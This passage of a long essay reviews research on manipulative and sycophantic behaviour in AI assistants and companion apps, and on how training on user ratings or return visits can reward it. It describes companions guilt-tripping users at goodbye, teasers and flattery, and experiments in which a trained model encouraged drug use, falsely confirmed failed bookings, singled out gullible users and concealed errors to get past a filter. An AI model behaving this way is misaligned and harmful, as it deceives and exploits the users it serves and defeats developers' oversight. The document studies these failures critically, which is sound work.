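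The list covers possible dark patterns and doesn't measure how common they are. Some entries are hypothetical, such as a threat to delete a companion's memories unless the user pays. Many others, such as default settings, login streaks and price tiers, are ordinary product design decisions. Training is a likely source of only a minority, including sycophancy, pretended feelings, appeals to guilt and teasers that invite another message.

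Joshi and colleagues include unintentional patterns in their broad list of dark patterns. They count hallucinations, though most are plain errors. When someone wanted advice on furniture, ChatGPT and Claude asked about room dimensions and budget, and Joshi and colleagues classify those questions as a tactic that gets people to share too much. A good interior designer would ask the same things, and they accept that such questions can be helpful.

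*Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, describes seven designs that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" in the product's interest: baiting users into arguments, isolating them from other people, manufacturing intimacy, endlessly coaxing them to continue, soliciting care, validating them excessively, and making them doubt their own views. The examples come from people in romantic relationships with chatbots, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's test conversations on Character.ai. One user said that arguments with a companion quickly used up the free messages, after which they had to pay. The paper establishes that these patterns occur but not how often, because it gives no frequencies and the people in relationships with chatbots chose which excerpts to share.

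### Follow-up questions and praise

General-purpose assistants often end an answer by offering to do more. Hiniker and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Claude frequently affirm the request, answer it, and then ask a question that could extend the conversation, such as whether the user would like more ways to cook potatoes. These offers probably increase the number of messages, but a single one is hard to call manipulative because it is honest and easy to ignore.

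A teaser, by contrast, hints at further information without giving it. Joshi and colleagues reproduce a ChatGPT answer that does this and adds, "If you want, I'll tell you what it is." If the information belonged in the answer, leaving it out can raise the message count but doesn't help the user. Goedecke considers such endings less dark than sycophancy but "still kind of manipulative", and notes that GPT-5 produced them so often that OpenAI offered a setting to turn them off. OpenAI can roughly check whether users endorse the teasers by showing this setting to a random sample of them and counting how many switch the teasers off.

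Praise for a weak business plan is a clearer case if the praise is sycophantic, but the model may just be bad at judging business plans. Submitting the same plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, can test this. If the verdict is better when the plan is the user's own, the model is responding to the person rather than the plan. Goedecke advises users to pretend that their work is someone else's for this reason. If such praise also raises ratings or return visits, it is a dark-pattern outcome. Someone about to invest their savings would be unlikely to endorse the praise if they learned that the model praises nearly everybody's plan.

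### Guilt at the goodbye

The best evidence on any of these cases concerns farewells. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first checks whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. In three sets of real conversations, 11 to 23 per cent contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

The researchers then audited six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with the chatbot, after which the researchers sent a goodbye such as "It's time for me to head out" and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies per app, and two of the researchers sorted them by hand.

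In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies used an emotionally manipulative tactic. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, used none. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 adults chat for fifteen minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Each participant got one of six replies at random and could leave at once or stay up to ten minutes longer. In a separate experiment, 1,137 Americans read a short exchange ending in one of the same replies, except that the neutral one was blander, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

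| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Neglect ("I exist solely for you") | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out ("I want to say one more thing") | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
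| Restraint ("Grabs you by the arm") | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer, but not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote again after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and many wrote back only to be polite. Guilt therefore meets all the conditions for a dark-pattern outcome, at least where the company measures messages or minutes.

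People resented pleading and restraint, which made them much more inclined to leave the app and warn others about it. The teaser worked best and provoked no measurable backlash, even though readers rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. The mild dark patterns that Luguri and Strahilevitz tested also worked without measurable backlash. A company that relies on complaints to find manipulation will therefore remove the pleading and keep the teaser.

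De Freitas and colleagues report up to 14 times as much engagement, but the effect is smaller than that sounds because the neutral reply produced almost none. The best tactic added about three messages and 80 seconds. Some of the difference would appear with any open-ended reply, since the neutral reply closed the conversation and "one more thing" invites an answer. People who say they would leave an app may not do so, and a trial lasting months could show whether the pleading apps lose users.

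### Companions that miss people, and flattery on request

When a chatbot tells a returning user "I missed you", the statement is literally false, because the chatbot wasn't waiting for them. Whether it misleads the user depends on what they signed up for. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) distinguishes companion systems, which build up a history with one person in order to form a bond, from tools and services, which treat people more like a shopkeeper treats customers. Someone who chose a companion and knows that its feelings are part of the fiction may well endorse the statement. It would be odd, and harder to defend, coming from an assistant that does tax returns.

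Timing also matters. The line puts pressure on a decision when it appears in a notification after three days' absence or on the page for cancelling a subscription, but not when it is used as a greeting. One user told Hiniker and colleagues about a companion that would say "Don't abandon me" in the middle of a cheerful chat. The user could press a button for a different reply but felt bad about doing so. The Commission's guidelines make a similar distinction, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. They list companions designed to be engaging, "without manipulative or deceptive practices", among the systems unlikely to cause significant harm.

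A user who asks for flattery has endorsed it in advance. It is fine for an assistant to praise someone's poems because they asked for encouragement, and they can discount the praise. But that request doesn't obviously extend to a question about remortgaging the house to publish the poems, and an assistant that keeps flattering them at that point is doing the same thing as in the business plan example. If the company makes flattery the default, users who never change the setting haven't asked for it.

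### What users notice and whom they blame

Benchmarks such as DarkBench use a model to judge whether answers are manipulative, whereas Shi and colleagues asked people. They interviewed 34 regular users of language models, all under 30, and showed each one eleven pairs of answers based on real incidents. Only one answer in each pair contained a dark pattern, but the participants weren't told this.

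Participants noticed manipulation less often when it looked like ordinary politeness or thoroughness than when it was blatant. Of the 34 participants, 31 objected to a chatbot that became sexual with a fourteen-year-old, and 31 objected to unrequested product recommendations. Only 17 noticed excessive flattery, and 19 noticed padding that prolonged the exchange.

Participants still preferred the manipulative answer in about 18 per cent of the cases where they recognised a dark pattern. For flattery, the share was 8 out of 25. These figures are rough because the paper's counts of who recognised which pattern are inconsistent. Even so, they give reason to doubt that every user would reject flattery once someone explained it.

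People can change their minds about a response after seeing an alternative. One participant found it "heart-warming" when the assistant praised a user for stopping their medication, but felt deceived after reading the more careful answer. A fair test of whether people endorse a behaviour would therefore show them the alternative as well as asking whether they liked the response.

Participants also disagreed about who was to blame. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it produced a list of dubious academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. In the flattery scenario, 6 blamed the user. Earlier research on fixed interfaces found that people overwhelmingly blame the business. These opinions don't settle who is responsible, but they affect what companies can do without consequences. Brignull's website worked by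 shaming companies, which is harder when some customers blame the software or themselves.

### Finding a pattern does not show what caused it

None of these studies shows that training on user feedback produced the behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the manipulative farewells came from optimising the model, from developers' instructions or from fine-tuning. They could also come from pretraining data, which includes plenty of fiction in which people beg their lovers to stay, or from users, who write many of the characters on companion apps. An auditor who sees only the reply can't tell which of these produced it.

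Differences between apps also don't show whether rewarding engagement causes these replies. Flourish's clean record suggests that companies can avoid them, but it doesn't show which of its choices made the difference. Chai, whose researchers had published experiments on using conversation length to choose replies, had the lowest rate of the five apps that used the tactics. This is weak evidence against rewarding length as the main cause, because the experiments date from 2023 and the app may have changed since. At Meta, training for hearts made the assistant say goodbye more often. To isolate the effect of a reward, researchers have to train the same model with and without it and compare the results.

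## Whether approval and return visits track users' interests

The case against training on user feedback rests on the premise that people sometimes favour answers that are bad for them. If they never did, training an assistant on ratings or return visits would just make it more useful. Feedback can diverge from a user's interests for at least three reasons.

Users' approval can diverge from their interests because people like to be validated. Suppose someone who has fallen out with a sister asks an assistant who was right. They would enjoy reading an answer that takes their side, but the quarrel is more likely to end if the answer mentions their share of the blame.

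Users' short-sightedness matters when the harm comes after they rate the response. A student who gets a finished essay from an assistant is grateful at the time but finds out in the exam how little they learned.

Users also often can't see what the assistant did. If it summarises a rental contract and leaves out the penalty for moving out early, tenants who need the summary are unlikely to know the contract well enough to notice, so they have no reason to withhold a thumbs-up.

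Asking users for a rating a month later would help in the essay case. The later rating would reflect the missing penalty only if the tenant had moved out by then. The person who fell out with their sister may still be sure that they were right, so their rating may not change.

### When more use means less benefit

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of short-sighted use of platforms such as video apps. They compare the platform to a host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and refills the bowl, although the guest may have hoped someone would take it away. Like the host, the platform in the model means well, but it judges users' happiness by how long they stay.

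The user in this model has both impulses and considered preferences. After each item, impulse takes over with probability p, and the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, considered preference decides whether to continue. By that standard, an item is worth v on average and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item there is also a probability of 1 − q that the user has had enough, and from then on items are worth nothing to them but still cost W. On average:

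items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wants, and the second covers those they consume on impulse after they have had enough. The user stays away if the net benefit would be negative.

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1 (these numbers are invented):

| Version of the app | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
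|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| Much harder to stop | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

Session length doubles if the app stays interesting for longer, and it also doubles if the app becomes much harder to stop using. The first change doubles the user's benefit and the second eliminates it, but a platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. As the app becomes harder to stop using, sessions keep getting longer until p rises above 5/6, when the user quits altogether.

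Items that are harder to resist may also be better. If v is 2 + p, the benefit grows from 5 to about 6.5 as p rises from 0 to 0.55 and sessions lengthen to 6.2 items. The benefit then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and sessions last 14.5 items. Benefit therefore rises with longer use only up to a point, after which it falls, and session lengths alone aren't enough to locate that point.

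An assistant probably prompts less impulsive use than a video feed, because users have to think of something to type before continuing. Teasers such as "I want to say one more thing" remove some of that protection. The model also assumes that users know how much their visits are worth overall. If they do, anyone who keeps coming back must expect to gain something, though possibly very little. The tenant with the contract doesn't know this, and may keep returning to an assistant that is costing them money.

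*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence from a study of 806 Twitter users recruited in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked the user whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

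Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But users liked the algorithm's selection only slightly more than the chronological list overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they liked the political tweets it chose less than those in the chronological list, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm also favoured tweets that were angrier and more hostile to the other political side.

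Asking people what they want isn't a complete solution either. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by users' stated wishes, anger and partisanship fell, but mainly because users saw fewer tweets from their opponents. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. People can evidently still prefer validation after briefly considering what they want.

These effects are small, the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the re-ranking covered only about twenty tweets per person. Twitter also selects from posts written by other people, whereas an assistant writes its own answers, so the study is better evidence about engagement metrics in general than about chatbots.

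### Better ratings for worse advice

The most direct evidence on assistants comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested eleven leading language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models' answers supported the poster 51 per cent of the time on average.

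The researchers then measured how such answers affect people. In two experiments, 1,605 Americans imagined being in one of four disputes in which the forum had blamed the person asking. They then read a randomly assigned reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In a third experiment, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a randomly assigned chatbot that was either sycophantic or critical.

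In the live chats, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were roughly twice as large in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote messages to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received flattering advice.

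Across the three experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and said they were about 13 per cent more likely to return to it with similar questions. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". They enjoyed the validation without recognising it, so two of the three causes of divergence were present.

Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with open disapproval, because readers tended to take "neutral" replies as approval, so the gap might be smaller for a tactful answer that raised the other person's point of view. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The 13 per cent is a rise in a score on a seven-point scale after a single session, and it could correspond to many more visits or hardly any. Even so, the experiments show that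 the same answers can raise approval and the wish to return while making people less inclined to mend a relationship.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar pattern in real conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers worked. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by whether they could distort users' beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgement, or take over personal decisions and actions. They call this "disempowerment potential" because in most cases they couldn't tell whether any harm followed.

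Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which includes confirming a user's delusions, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health, and fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations flagged for each of the three kinds of distortion had a higher-than-average share of thumbs-up ratings. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. Some of these users had confronted supposed conspirators or ended relationships.

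Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". The low ratings are partly a product of the method, since the researchers identified these cases largely by users' expressions of regret. But they are consistent with the idea that people lower their ratings for harm only when they notice it.

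We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the distortion caused the approval. People who want validation may give high ratings anyway, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Cheng and colleagues' experiments make that comparison for interpersonal disputes, and the results suggest that distortion does increase approval.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model favoured disempowering answers, as users' ratings did. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to select the best. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as answers chosen at random, so the reward model neither reproduced the preference in users' ratings nor counteracted it.

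### The case for return visits

A company could accept all this and still argue for tracking whether people come back, as OpenAI did in August 2025. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, it wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It also checks how often they return, from daily to monthly, and takes repeat visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful to them. The company expects that people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to subscribe "for the long haul".

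There is a good case that return visits track users' interests better than immediate approval does. A thumbs-up comes seconds after the answer, but someone deciding whether to return next week has had time to learn whether the code ran or whether the doctor agreed about the lab results. A subscriber who renews has used the assistant for a month and is paying to keep it. Rival assistants are easy to try, so people who feel cheated can leave.

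A flat subscription also removes one motive for wasting people's time. Each message uses computing power and brings in no extra money, so the company profits most from subscribers who get a good answer quickly, leave and renew. OpenAI similarly says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. For example, training the mental health chatbot Ash to bring users back made their sessions shorter.

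Work on social media also supports this. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a day of discussion among 18 specialists, including staff from seven large platforms. They concluded that signals other than engagement can improve results for both platforms and society. If so, a company can use these signals to serve its users without giving up revenue.

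I think OpenAI is right about much of what people do with assistants, such as debugging a spreadsheet or translating a letter. But the argument depends on users learning from experience whether the assistant helped. If the assistant wrongly convinces someone that their sister was to blame, that person may never learn that it didn't help. In the simulations for Ash, rewarding agreement with the user achieved nearly all of the predicted gain in retention.

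### Habit, loneliness and dependence

People also return to things that do them little good, and they still count as retained users. Some open the same app every morning out of habit. Others have no one else to talk to at night, or no longer trust themselves to write an email without help.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether people's desire to return to an AI can diverge from how much they enjoy and benefit from using it. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to shift its behaviour. They varied the vector's strength and sign to produce five versions of the same model, from cold and formal to very warm and eager to form a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for four weeks, with a five-to-ten-minute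 conversation every weekday.

In the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Participants never rated the warm versions as significantly more helpful. Yet those who used them felt 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

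Four weeks of conversations brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychosocial health, so their desire for more was not a sign that the conversations were helping them.

Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British politics. Compared with the political conversations, the personal ones increased people's reliance on the assistant by 8.6 points, although people rated it 4.3 points less helpful.

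This trial is the best evidence against treating return visits as proof of usefulness, because it was randomised. However, the differences were modest, and the sessions were scheduled, so attendance doesn't show how often people would have come back unprompted. The lack of benefit also doesn't amount to harm, since a person may reasonably enjoy a chat that leaves their health unchanged.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran two studies of ChatGPT. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 4,000 users and used automated checks to look for signs of emotional engagement in over 3 million conversations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. The trial measured loneliness,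 time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a joint summary by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, reports that emotional conversations were rare and concentrated in a small group, even among heavy users of the voice mode. It also reports that longer daily use was associated with worse outcomes in the trial.

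The correlation doesn't establish that heavy use made people worse off. The researchers randomised features such as voice or text and the kind of conversation, but participants decided how long to talk. People who were already becoming lonelier may have talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Something else, such as losing a job, could also have given people more free time and lowered their spirits. To separate these explanations, a trial would have to randomise the amount of use, for instance by giving one group a daily limit.

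Whether loneliness causes chatbot use or results from it matters less for judging retention as a signal than it might seem. If loneliness drives people to the chatbot, frequent visits partly measure loneliness, whether or not the chatbot adds to it. A developer who rewards return visits then gives extra weight to lonely people's reactions.

Non-personal conversations also carried risks in the trial. They tended to increase emotional dependence, especially among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, also with less dependence and less problematic use. The participants were adults in the United States who described their own feelings over a single month, so these results are more useful as a reason to run further trials than as a guide to product design.

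### What advertising changes

OpenAI made its case for return visits when ChatGPT had no ads. The company launched ads in February 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. By late October, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief financial officer, ChatGPT's ad revenue was running at $3 billion a year after the Cyber Monday peak, up from $2 billion before the holidays. Divided among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, that is still only about $2.50 per person per year.

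Before February, a free user's extra messages cost OpenAI money and earned nothing directly. Now they also let it show more advertisements. The argument that a company gains nothing from prolonging conversations still holds for subscribers who see no advertisements, but it is now weaker for everyone else.

OpenAI has taken steps to keep advertising out of ChatGPT's answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a separate system that reads the context of the conversation and searches for suitable ads. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says that advertising does not influence the answers and that it tries to keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable moments.

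These measures address the fear that advertisers could buy recommendations, but they don't remove the incentive to make people use ChatGPT more. An answer that no advertiser influenced can still end with a teaser that keeps the user around for the next advertisement. Keeping advertisements away from vulnerable moments helps, since it stops OpenAI from earning money directly from the conversations where dependence is most worrying. But a lonely person who talks to ChatGPT every night will sometimes ask about products such as shoes, and OpenAI can show them advertisements then.

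None of these reports suggests that OpenAI trains or selects its models on advertising revenue. The risk is that revenue could gradually influence which models it releases. If a team compares two versions of ChatGPT and one earns more from free users, somebody will have to argue for releasing the one that earns less.

In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which it presented in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. Because that conversation is the advertisement, separating advertisements from conversations doesn't protect the user. If a business tuned such an agent on sales, the business would have the same incentives as the shops that tested their opt-out buttons.

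### Where each signal is most likely to mislead

None of these studies compared all the signals on the same users, so any ranking involves judgement. This one rates how likely each signal is to reward something that is bad for the user:

| Signal | Coding | Factual questions | Personal advice | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return visit or renewed subscription | Low | Low | Medium | High |
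| Choice between two answers | Low | Medium | High | Medium |
| Thumbs up or heart | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Conversation length | High | High | High | High |

Conversation length is the worst signal for almost every use. A correct answer to a factual question often ends the conversation, and a programmer who sends thirty messages may be trying to fix the same bug for the thirtieth time. Length is easiest to defend as a signal for companionship, where people come for the conversation itself, but teasers and guilt prolong those conversations too.

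Users' taste for validation biases both thumbs-up ratings and choices between two answers. Choices are somewhat safer because seeing an alternative can help the user notice flattery, but the comparison doesn't help much with facts the user can't check. Both signals are poor for personal advice, since people asking about their own quarrels have a stake in the verdict and seldom hear the other side.

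Return visits are the best of the four for coding and factual questions, where mistakes tend to come to light. They still miss some mistakes, such as a security hole that nobody has exploited yet. They are less reliable for advice, because a person can keep trusting bad advice for years.

For companionship, return visits may be a worse measure of users' interests than ratings. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants' enthusiasm for the warm versions declined over the month while their attachment grew. A developer would have learned more by asking them in the fourth week how engaging the conversations were than by counting how many wanted to continue. Ratings from the first few days, however, would have been too favourable.

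Developers who use any of these signals therefore need to check each kind of use separately. Software development accounts for about 40 per cent of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, so a signal that works for code but fails for family quarrels can look fine on average. Twitter's ranking also looked fine on average until Milli and colleagues examined political tweets separately.

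## Experiments that train models on simulated user approval

People sometimes reward answers that harm them, but an assistant will learn to give such answers only if it produces some during training and the training makes them more common. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens, using language models to play the users.

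### Four settings and a scripted user

The researchers built four settings. In the therapy setting, a user confides in a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling, anger or drug use. In the booking setting, a user asks for a restaurant table, event ticket, flight or hotel room, but the booking tool always returns an error that only the chatbot can see. In the advice setting, a user who is unsure about a risky step, such as skipping medication, asks the chatbot about it and later reports what happened. In the politics setting, a user with firm views asks the chatbot for its opinion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so no training run had to use the same one twice.

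A language model rated each answer from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. In three settings the rater was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that was also the assistant being trained. For advice on actions, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini because they found Llama too unrealistic in that setting.

The rating model's instructions determined what the simulated user would reward. When the user was tempted to overspend, the instructions stated that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". For booking tasks, the instructions mentioned only that the user dislikes errors and long, repetitive answers. When the chatbot gave advice on actions, the risky step always turned out well, so users were in a good mood when they rated the chatbot's next message.

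In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the current model and ranked them by rating. They treated the top sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, so every 160 conversations supplied ten good examples and ten bad ones. They trained the model on these examples with KTO, the method for unpaired ratings, and began the next round with the updated model.

Nothing in the assistant's instructions called for deception, and the booking instructions prohibited the assistant from giving ticket details that hadn't come from a successful search.

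### What the models learned

Before training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct behaved well almost everywhere, apart from some lapses in advice on actions. Within a few rounds, it had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings, and this became more extreme as training went on. Ratings from the simulated users rose at the same time:

| Setting | Average rating before | Average rating after | What the model learned to do |
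|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 4.30 | 8.61 | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking | 2.91 | 8.28 | Confirm bookings that had failed |
| Advice on actions | 8.35 | 9.50 | Play down risks so that users go ahead |
| Politics | 6.76 | 9.62 | Agree with extreme views |

In one simulated conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose asked about taking heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained model called it a great idea. In another, the model told a couple that their anniversary table was booked, even though the reservation system was down. A transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, and the model suggested taking "a little break". When the patient said they had skipped it and felt wonderful, the model congratulated them.

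The training method could find such answers only through random variation. Slightly more indulgent answers tended to get higher ratings, so the best-rated answers in the next round were more indulgent still. Repeating this process can produce answers that the original model would almost never have given.

Some of the behaviour carried over to settings the model hadn't been trained on. A model trained only on action advice also learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Its average rating in booking was 7.68, close to the 8.28 of the model trained on booking. But the model trained on booking didn't become more indulgent in therapy talk, where its rating fell slightly, from 4.30 to 3.87.

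Williams and colleagues found similar increases in harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They also tried a simpler method than KTO, in which the model imitates only the best-rated conversations, and got similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. This supports their view that the behaviour comes from the feedback rather than from a particular model or training method.

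### Why a small minority is enough

In these first experiments, every user was exploitable, meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. That assumption is reasonable for booking, where nobody can see the error, but not for therapy conversations, where many people would prefer a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed exploitable users with ordinary ones who rated sound advice highly.

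The model could see notes about each user, like those some assistants store in memory. The notes described exploitable users as, for example, treating the therapist's word as absolute truth, and other users as making their own decisions. Even when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the model learned to behave harmfully with them and appropriately with the rest.

The researchers illustrated this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife. Both sent the same message, and only the notes on their character differed. The model encouraged the independent Mateo to look for the causes of his anger. It told the gullible one that his staff were incompetent and that he should shout more often.

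Ratings from the two kinds of user show why training leads there. The last column is my calculation for a population with 2 per cent exploitable users:

| Model | Rating from exploitable users | Rating from ordinary users | Average across the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained on exploitable users only | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Trained with 2 per cent exploitable | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

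Encouraging everyone's worst impulses would be disastrous for the average rating, because ordinary users hate it. But the model can choose its answer after reading the notes. If q is the share of exploitable users, then:

average rating = q × (rating from exploitable users) + (1 − q) × (rating from ordinary users)

A model that can tell the two groups apart can raise each group's ratings separately. The minority's share of users, q, affects how much exploiting them raises the average rating, but not which answer they rate highest. A smaller q therefore slows learning but doesn't change which behavior training favors.

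The harm is also hard to see in the average, which rises by 0.39 points in the example. Pleasing ordinary users more accounts for 0.34 of that rise, and exploiting the others for only 0.04. A developer who watched the average would see a real improvement for 98 per cent of users and have no reason to suspect harm to the remaining 2 per cent.

Compared with the model before training, a harmful answer scores 4.31 points higher with an exploitable user and 5.37 points lower with an ordinary one. If the model can't tell users apart, a harmful answer therefore raises its expected score only if the chance that the user is exploitable exceeds 5.37/(4.31 + 5.37), or 55 per cent. If 2 per cent of users are exploitable, a clue has to be about 60 times as common among them as among other users to raise the chance that far. An explicit note that the user is gullible can do this, but a slightly needy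 opening message probably can't.

Follow-up experiments tested weaker clues. In one, exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use the colour faster than it had learned to use the notes on gullibility. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. In the hardest versions, the opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, so the model had to rely on how users replied. In these versions, 75 per cent of conversations with exploitable users were harmful, as were 20 per cent of those with ordinary users whom the model had mistaken for exploitable ones.

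But half the users in these follow-ups were exploitable, so a clue had to be only about 1.25 times as common among them as among other users for harmful behavior to earn more reward on average. The experiments therefore show that a model can target a tiny minority using explicit notes and a large group using subtle hints, but not that it can find a tiny minority using subtle hints.

### Safety data and filters

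Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round, using examples from two public datasets of harmless and harmful answers for up to 75 per cent of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. A likely reason is that the safety examples came from other conversations, so the model could learn to answer those well and still indulge the exploitable users. Meta's experiment with hearts also applied its safety reward to a separate set of requests, so a developer can't assume that a safety reward protects the conversations where user feedback applies.

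They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. To identify these, they tried a plain question about harm, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the strict scale and the bad examples didn't add up when the two were combined.

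In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. In one conversation, a user wanted tickets for *Swan Lake* but mentioned that ballet might be a bit slow. When the ticket system failed, the model didn't mention the error. It agreed that the slow pace "might not be for everyone" and suggested looking at other performances. The judge's input included the error, and its instructions specifically described hiding errors as deception, but it still let many such conversations through.

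This outcome is worse than the original lie in that the user is less likely to discover the deception. A couple with a false reservation will find out at the restaurant, but someone who decides against the ballet may never learn that the ticket system was down.

Filtering failed differently in therapy talk and politics. The judge caught most of the seriously harmful conversations, but training on the remaining borderline ones still made the model harmful. For instance, a lorry driver argued that smoking kept him alert at work, and the model agreed that it was a necessity.

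Suppose the judge scores harm from 1 to 5 and removes everything above 2. If exploitable users rate answers scored 2 higher than those scored 1, the remaining data still favours more indulgent answers. Training can then push the model past the cut-off, because an answer scored 4 is discarded rather than penalised. Cursor's coding model exploited a similar flaw when its developers discarded invalid commands instead of counting them as failures. Using rejected conversations as bad examples should help, but it wasn't enough in these experiments.

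### What the benchmarks missed

The researchers also ran three standard tests on their trained models. One measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. Another measures whether a model's feedback on an essay, poem or proof changes when the user says they wrote it or like it. In the third, a model completes each sentence 25 times, and the score is how often at least one of the endings is toxic. Higher scores are worse on all three.

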